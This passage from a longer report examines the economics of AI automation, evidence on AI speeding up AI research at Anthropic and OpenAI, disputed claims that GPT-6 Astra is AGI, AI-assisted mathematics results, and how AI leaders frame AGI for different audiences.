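Workers' share of income could fall to almost nothing without their wages falling. Suppose all workers together produce as much as 100 units of computing. They earn half of all income if the economy has 100 units of computing and 1% if it has 9,900, but they produce and earn the same amount in both cases. In the second case, the other 99% goes to whoever owns the computing. Most people could therefore become richer or be no better off than before, depending on who owns the computing and how governments tax it.

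| What machines can do | What happens to output | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of two equally important kinds of task, with an elasticity of 0.5 | It doubles, or quadruples if workers move to the other kind, and then stops growing | They rise for people doing the remaining work |
| All production | It grows as fast as people reinvest in machines, and faster after each invention | They no longer rise just because there are more machines |
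| All production and research | It may accelerate, unless ideas become harder to find too quickly | The same |
| All bottleneck work, in Restrepo's model | It grows with computing power | They approach the cost of the computing that would replace the worker |

The models with full automation leave out the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, and say his predictions are about a world with AGI and abundant computing. Abundant computing is an important condition. The stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled each year. Total output couldn't grow that fast, because people or machines have to build the chip factories and power stations. Restrepo's model is about the long run, so it is a poor guide to the first ten years after AGI.

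### Research as a feedback loop

AI research might accelerate much sooner than the whole economy, because a better algorithm doesn't need a new factory. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, is a feedback loop. Most technologies have a weak version of this loop, as when engineers use computers to design computer chips. The loop accelerates only if each round of progress yields more than the next round requires.

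Suppose it takes a year to double the efficiency of AI algorithms, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last. If each doubling also makes research 2.4 times as productive, the second takes ten months and the third a little over eight. If that pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years. If each doubling makes research only 1.5 times as productive, the second takes 16 months and the third more than 21. AI contributes to its own improvement in both cases, but in the second, progress slows unless the developer hires more people or buys more chips.

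In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to find out which case we are in. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He and his colleagues ask when AI would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps getting faster without any growth in human staff or in the computing power used for training. They point out that fully automating research wouldn't guarantee this, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the machines improve. This contrasts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. The acceleration could also begin while people still do some of the research.

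Their condition for it is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

Return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each number is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast the resources used to improve them grow. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that developers need about a third as much computing as the year before to train a model of a given ability. Research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. That makes the return about 1, so research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

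They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Based on past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point. One point is the difference between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

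Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence for the second number in the formula, the effect of capability on research effort. They estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop isn't strong enough yet. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure for that period was probably lower, since people overestimate how much AI helps them, but that it is rising.

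Both the rough estimate of 9% and the 15% threshold are uncertain. One estimate the paper cites has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year rather than threefold, once improvements after the first stage of training are included. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2, and the threshold would fall to around 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. On the other hand, METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be 2% to 4% a point. The paper's method is probably more useful than its answer, because it identifies which numbers matter, and the companies already have data on several of them.

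### What could slow the loop

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments and other development. If good experiments need large amounts of computing, a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. But the shortage matters less if cleverer researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. How well researchers can make up for a lack of computing is one of the main unanswered questions about recursive self-improvement. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

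AI might also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose preparing a model takes two steps of 50 computing hours each. If AI cut one step to almost no time, the total would fall from 100 hours to about 50, and further progress on that step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up, then stalls until AI starts improving the other step. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

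The easiest improvements may run out as well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will look more useful on the first day than it really is, because the remaining apples are all higher up.

Deciding which problem to work on has been harder to automate than writing code, but AI is improving at that too. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's. In April 2026, its model Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test involved choosing the next step in an existing project, which is easier than thinking of a new one. The result still gives some reason to doubt that human judgement will keep limiting the speed of research.

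The remaining limits are outside the laboratory. Better algorithms may deliver their full benefit only in very large training runs, so companies may still need more chips. Models may also need new kinds of data. AI can help pay for both, because a company can spend the revenue from a more capable model on chips and data. This feedback loop already exists, but local opposition can slow it. In the first three months of 2026, American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects after people nearby objected.

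### Measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that none of the areas Anthropic measured was at AL5.

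Anthropic describes the index as a prototype. It compiled the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and has said it used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast the research moves. If Claude led 26% of the tasks but each one still required a week's wait for experimental results, research could speed up very little.

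METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the closest that outsiders have come to observing the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on training, computing and the test results of unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing wasn't the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

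Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026). The two figures could both be right, though. If just over half of the research went 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole would go about twice as fast, much as in the clinic.

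Self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace to keep rising, not just to double once. METR saw no important obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

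Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). METR also warned that the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

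OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart from OpenAI's September report showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

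Researchers who spend $600 a day on something presumably find it useful, but spending measures research input, not output. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

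### From faster research to a faster economy

Even if AI research did accelerate on its own, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in most other work. AI research could accelerate itself with only the narrow kind. An AI system can find out within hours whether a change to some code made training cheaper, then try again. A hospital might need two years to find out whether a new way of scheduling nurses reduced mistakes, and by then it would have changed other things too. Developers can train a model on thousands of results from code experiments, but they have very few from changes like the hospital's.

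AI could therefore become far better than people at programming, mathematics and designing new AI while improving only slowly at running a hospital. That would greatly affect computer security and competition between countries, but it might not raise GDP much at first. It could also mislead people about how general the systems were, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to check. METR gives this as one reason its own figure might overstate Anthropic's real progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

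The narrow loop might still lead to broad abilities. A system aimed only at raising benchmark scores could find a way for models to learn from a few examples and keep learning after release. That would address both the memory problem Hendrycks and colleagues identified and the shortage of examples in hospitals. The new model would still need time in a hospital to learn how the hospital works, but it could learn in weeks, like a new employee, without its developers first having to collect thousands of cases.

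## Has AGI already arrived?

A model that learned a hospital's routines in a few weeks would satisfy most people's idea of AGI. Nobody has shown one yet, but some people in the industry think today's models are already AGI. They are usually thinking of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

At a briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoting The New Stack).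 He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era".

His own opinion was less guarded. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

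A few days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal reports that he also credited Nvidia's hardware, saying OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of the company's systems. But Business Standard reports that Huang had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, which would put its arrival before Astra.

Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, in an episode out by launch day (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He had suggested in an earlier interview that AGI might already have gone by unnoticed, and admitted that "we never defined that" (Windows Central).

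OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the world's most intelligent model but doesn't declare it AGI. The AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence. We can therefore check their statements only against other people's definitions.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most impressive result was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. It scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and the gap is mostly due to memory.

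With the standard harness, the model keeps any notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning between requests, so it has to work out again anything it didn't write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit within the model's input limit.

The results table in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the choice of harness matters more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its best score with the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

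There is a good case for the higher score. People remember what they tried a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter gives the model conditions closer to a human player's. OpenAI made this point in July, before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the same two changes helped an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI says the changes don't specifically target the benchmark.

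The higher score is a poor basis for comparing models, though. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level. If clearing every level with a helpful harness made a model AGI, Opus 5 would qualify too.

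With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, out of roughly 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, and says it was wrong. Astra's low move count is real evidence of progress by Chollet's standard of learning new skills efficiently. However, the run cost $19,000, as much as paying people for nearly 1,500 attempts at a game.

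ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that" Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a narrow format. A new manager at a failing shop has none of these. A discount that works in March may not work in April, and it isn't obvious whether to save the shop or close it. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra could not fully do.

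### Computer use and office work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so scores on office tasks are more relevant to OpenAI's standard. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, Astra scored 59.3% compared with Sol's 53.6%. The biggest gain was on AutomationBench, which tests whether models can carry out business processes with several steps. Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1%.

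These gains matter for the "highly autonomous" part of the Charter's definition, because a model that can use ordinary programs doesn't need a person to copy its answers into them. But OpenAI published no human scores for comparison, so the results don't show that Astra outperforms people. Astra also completed only two in five of the processes assigned to it, a rate that would be unacceptable for a human clerk.

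OpenAI's GDPval benchmark does compare AI with professionals, but the launch page gives no results for it or for the Remote Labor Index. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra dropped significantly below Sol on a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. TNW puts the drop on what seems to be the same test at around 80 points on a chess-style rating scale. If the scale works as it does in chess, judges would prefer Sol's work about 61% of the time. Astra gained a similar number of points on longer knowledge work, so it didn't get worse at all office tasks. Still, if Astra marked the arrival of AGI as the Charter defines it, it should have improved on the test designed to measure something close to that definition.

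When Astra launched, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, level with Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the ranking was out of date.

Some of OpenAI's published figures also changed after the launch. TNW reports that the figure for how often Astra makes things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and that a rival model's score on a mathematics test fell by nearly ten points before partly recovering. Two Stanford researchers accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a release. Both explanations are reasons not to base the claim that Astra is AGI on a few percentage points, though neither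 affects whether the claim is true.

### The AGI Society and the ten tasks

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conference, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It began by saying that none of them is generally accepted. The tests go back to Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. They include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

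For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society lists evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra. It says that Astra's results cover several of the proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody has directly tested Astra on others. This modest conclusion is useful because a long list of high scores can make it seem that someone has tested every component.

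The comparison also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus, the critic of the industry, agreed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus cited them in his reply to Huang. Seven are things that ordinary people or competent professionals can do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and the characters' motives
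- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours and solve its puzzles
- write a persuasive legal brief without citing imaginary cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a plain description
- turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence that a system is general. Only seven are within reach of ordinary professionals, so a system would need to complete at least one of these three to reach eight. Passing would be very good evidence of generality because the tasks have so little in common. But almost no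 person could pass, so a system that failed wouldn't be shown to be less general than a person.

Astra's results are most relevant to the video-game task, because ARC-AGI-3 tests much the same ability, although its games are smaller than commercial ones. Most of the other tasks depend on reliability over long material, such as a whole novel or a large program, and an average score on short tests is weak evidence of that reliability.

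### The case that AGI came in 2023

In a 2023 essay in *Noema*, several years before the argument about Astra, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University claimed that AGI was already here. Their reason was that the language models of the time could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but that historians now recognise as general-purpose. Later computers were vastly better, but they were still general-purpose computers.

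Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a language model, like a chess program, trains on one task, but that its task, predicting the next word, requires knowledge of almost everything people write about to do well. For example, working out who committed the crime helps in predicting the last word of a detective story. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to a much wider range of abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do arithmetic. He says language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

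In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, similarly argued that people often demand things of AI that they would never demand of a person, such as expertise in every subject or freedom from strange mistakes. By their reasoning, such gaps don't rule out general intelligence in a machine, just as being unable to speak Finnish doesn't rule it out in a doctor.

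This is a fair reply to anyone who requires perfection. It is less convincing about strange mistakes, because we know roughly what a doctor's gaps are like and can plan around them. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, also told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do, despite having read far less. That standard is much higher than Agüera y Arcas's, and no person could meet it.

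If AGI arrived in 2023, it can't be what company leaders say will change the world more than electricity, because most firms had still seen no effect on their productivity when Astra came out three years later. Anyone who accepts the 2023 date therefore has to apply those predictions to something else, such as the higher grades of AGI in the DeepMind scheme.

### Learning, reliability and physical work

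The most serious argument that AGI hasn't arrived is that models retain too little of what they learn. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and nobody has published a score for Astra. OpenAI's launch page describes an experimental feature of its programming tool that lets Astra keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work for anything the notes missed. This should help a programmer who returns to a bug after lunch, but it doesn't make the underlying model any better at fixing bugs.

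How much this matters depends partly on how well a model uses what it reads. Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of finding particular items in extremely long inputs, up from Sol's 73.8%. But TNW reports that Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning about long inputs. Work such as accounting requires both skills, because an accountant has to find old invoices and also notice when they don't add up.

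Reliability has improved but is still a problem. On OpenAI's test, the share of answers in which the model made something up fell from 12.2% to 4.2% between Sol and Astra. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, the rate fell from 92% to 51%. The tests measure different things, so neither number is the chance that a given answer is wrong. Both show a large improvement, but even the lower rates would be alarming in someone who dispenses medicine.

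Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. Astra can't tie a shoelace, for example, because it has no body. But definitions restricted to mental work don't require physical skills, and even the Charter's definition covers only "most" work. Walsh's argument is a good answer to the claim that Astra matches every human ability, though Brockman didn't claim that much.

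Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. But without a standard, we also can't say that Astra falls short of AGI.

### Originality and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Ben Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra, and that it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself. That he could do the same work is a weak objection, since AGI only has to match people. The claim that Astra lacks creativity is harder to defend after the mathematical results that came out that autumn.

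| Announced | Claim | Produced by | Status by late November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | Infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart (the previous best was 240) | People with GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI has published the proof |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | An unreleased OpenAI model | Probably right, but the paper and the computer-checked proof don't match |
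| 26 October | The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a thin needle, holds in every dimension | OpenAI | OpenAI has released the AI's output for experts to study |
| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can be, is false | OpenAI | The same |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four forces of nature, is mathematically sound | An unreleased OpenAI model | Five physicists accepted it on 10 November; the written proof is still secret |
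| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers thin out, is true | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | One leading mathematician is almost certain; reports of outside checks conflict |
| 20 November | A calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI | No outside check; part of the supporting material is unreleased |

Mathematicians take these claims seriously largely because of Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof once someone has rewritten it as code. Lean doesn't check whether the code states the right problem. A file might contain a valid proof about even numbers when the question was about all numbers, so people still have to compare the statement in the file with the original problem.

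The September result shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million problems, and included a paper and a Lean version. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

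That is a problem for one of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, which is to turn a written proof into code. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to put the proof into Lean. A correct proof of the same result by another route isn't a translation of the written one.

People also disputed where the Navier–Stokes proof came from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved but notes the controversy. Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

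The proof covers only the first of the Yang–Mills problem's two parts. The second, which concerns the absence of massless particles, remains open. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee OpenAI convened checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but its members don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten called it a "very important milestone", but he believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. This fits Amodei's view that a shortage of talent holds back many discoveries, and that AI could make up for it. Witten guesses that the second part, which has no work like Balaban's to build on, is "pretty far off".

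Two Hindustan Times articles differ on how thoroughly the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Three days later, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the code states the real hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists had checked only that the code runs. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. Alpöge chose the approach, but says Claude then "far outpaced me". He says he doesn't yet fully understand its part of the argument.

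If even half of these results hold up, it will be hard to argue that AI only repeats what people have already written. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work. But the results are weak evidence that Astra is AGI. The AGI Society makes the simplest objection, that a different, more capable system produced the Navier–Stokes proof. A machine can also excel at mathematics without being general, as Deep Blue excelled at chess, though these models can do far more than mathematics.

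Around the start of November, Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had gone from mostly less smart than our best scientists to mostly smarter since the beginning of the year. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) adds that he wanted people to "remain in control of the future". He gave no concrete evidence for the comparison, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. A month later, he said OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

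Altman has some public evidence for his comparison in mathematics, but less in biology. Astra scored 37.1% on GeneBench Pro and 60.3% on LifeSciBench, where it beat Sol by less than a point. OpenAI gave no scores for human scientists on either benchmark. Altman may be thinking of unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. He is also comparing only how smart people and machines are, but a top scientist's value lies partly in choosing a question that turns out to matter ten years later.

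### Which disagreements are about facts

Nobody has formally tested Astra against most definitions of AGI, so the verdicts below are judgements from the public results.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | What is still in dispute | Facts or words? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, and so did models in 2023 | Whether breadth alone deserves the name | Words |
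| "Emerging" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes, like ChatGPT in 2023 | Whether the lowest grade counts as AGI | Words |
| "Competent" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Possibly | How it compares with skilled adults; how many tasks make a "wide range" | Both |
| Full marks in ten mental domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | How much it retains; whether notes count as memory | Both |
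| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not shown, beyond the games | Whether it can learn long, open-ended skills | Facts |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown | Its record against professionals; which work counts | Both |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Probably not | Whether it beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Mostly facts |
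| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not shown | How it does on each task | Mostly facts |
| World growth of 10% (Nadella) | No | Very little | Facts |

Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree about everything Astra did over a year and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, so more testing won't settle their disagreement. Testing would help show whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, at least for desk work. An independent group could give Astra and experienced professionals the same jobs for six months, with changing instructions and difficult clients, and count how often employers preferred Astra's work. The group would still have to decide whether to include physical work such as plumbing.

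Brockman's claim is harder to assess. He may have had in mind a definition that Astra meets, but he didn't give one, and no test could disprove a claim about a "spiritual concept".

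## How AI leaders present AGI to different audiences

Brockman welcomed people to the "AGI era" at a press briefing for a new product. Company leaders also talk about AGI to staff, legislators and investors. These audiences want different things from the leaders and can hold them to what they say in different ways.

| Channel | What it is mainly for | Example | What happens if the claim is wrong |
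| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission statement | Giving staff and backers a purpose | OpenAI's aim that AGI benefit all of humanity | Very little, since it sets no date |
| Long essay | Persuading people who follow the subject | Amodei on powerful AI | Critics take the reasoning apart |
| Product launch | Winning customers | Brockman on Astra | Testers and rivals publish other scores |
| Interview | Publicity | Jensen Huang on a podcast | Usually just embarrassment |
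| Testimony | Influencing laws | Altman before the US Senate | Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime |
| Documents for investors | Raising money and disclosing risks | Meta's quarterly report | Investors and regulators can sue |

The legal threats in the last two rows work best against statements that someone can disprove. "AGI has arrived" is hard to disprove if the speaker hasn't defined AGI, so it is legally safer to say than a sales forecast.

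### From AGI to several kinds of superintelligence

In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That August, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people and companies define it differently. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, finds this retreat from the term striking because OpenAI's head of sales had called her team "AGI Sherpas".

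The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can know how to build something and still dislike its name. The August remark is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's mission, which still refers to AGI. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki listed three main goals for OpenAI, including giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". If the term is too vague to be useful, nobody will be able to tell whether OpenAI has met that goal.

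TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* notes that Altman's 2026 statement of principles mentions AGI only in passing, and argues that he used much stronger language in an essay eleven months earlier. But the passage it quotes from that essay is about "digital superintelligence", and the 2026 statement also discusses superintelligence. Altman had toned down his predictions, but his goal was at least as ambitious.

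Other leaders have replaced the term altogether:

- **Powerful AI.** Amodei wrote in 2024 that "AGI" was imprecise and had picked up too much science fiction and hype. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has since called it "outdated", according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*.
- **Personal superintelligence.** Zuckerberg uses this term for AI that serves each person's own goals. Siegler sees this as a way for Meta to avoid looking like a late entrant in a race that others had started.
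- **Humanist superintelligence.** Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, chose this name in November 2025 for advanced AI built to work "in service of, people and humanity". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that he promised to develop safety measures alongside new abilities.
- **Useful general intelligence.** Digitpatrox lists this as Amazon's version.

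Amodei's term came with a list of abilities that people could at least try to check. "Personal", "humanist" and "useful" describe whom the AI is supposed to serve or what the company values, but not what the system has to be able to do. Zuckerberg and Suleyman could therefore both announce success without anyone being able to show they were wrong.

Gizmodo suspects that companies dropped "AGI" because language models can't achieve it. Goldman mentions disappointment with GPT-5, released that August. These explanations fit Altman's remark better than the choices of Meta and Microsoft, which switched to a word that usually means something more capable than AGI. They also don't explain why OpenAI went back to talking about AGI a year later, when it was selling a stronger model.

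Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Goldman that calling the term useless helps OpenAI avoid regulation. He compared it to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is a drug. A law that applied only to "AGI" would be easy to escape if nobody agreed on what AGI was, but this confusion gives companies only limited protection because lawmakers can base rules on computing power or dangerous abilities instead.

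### Altman's testimony to the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits.

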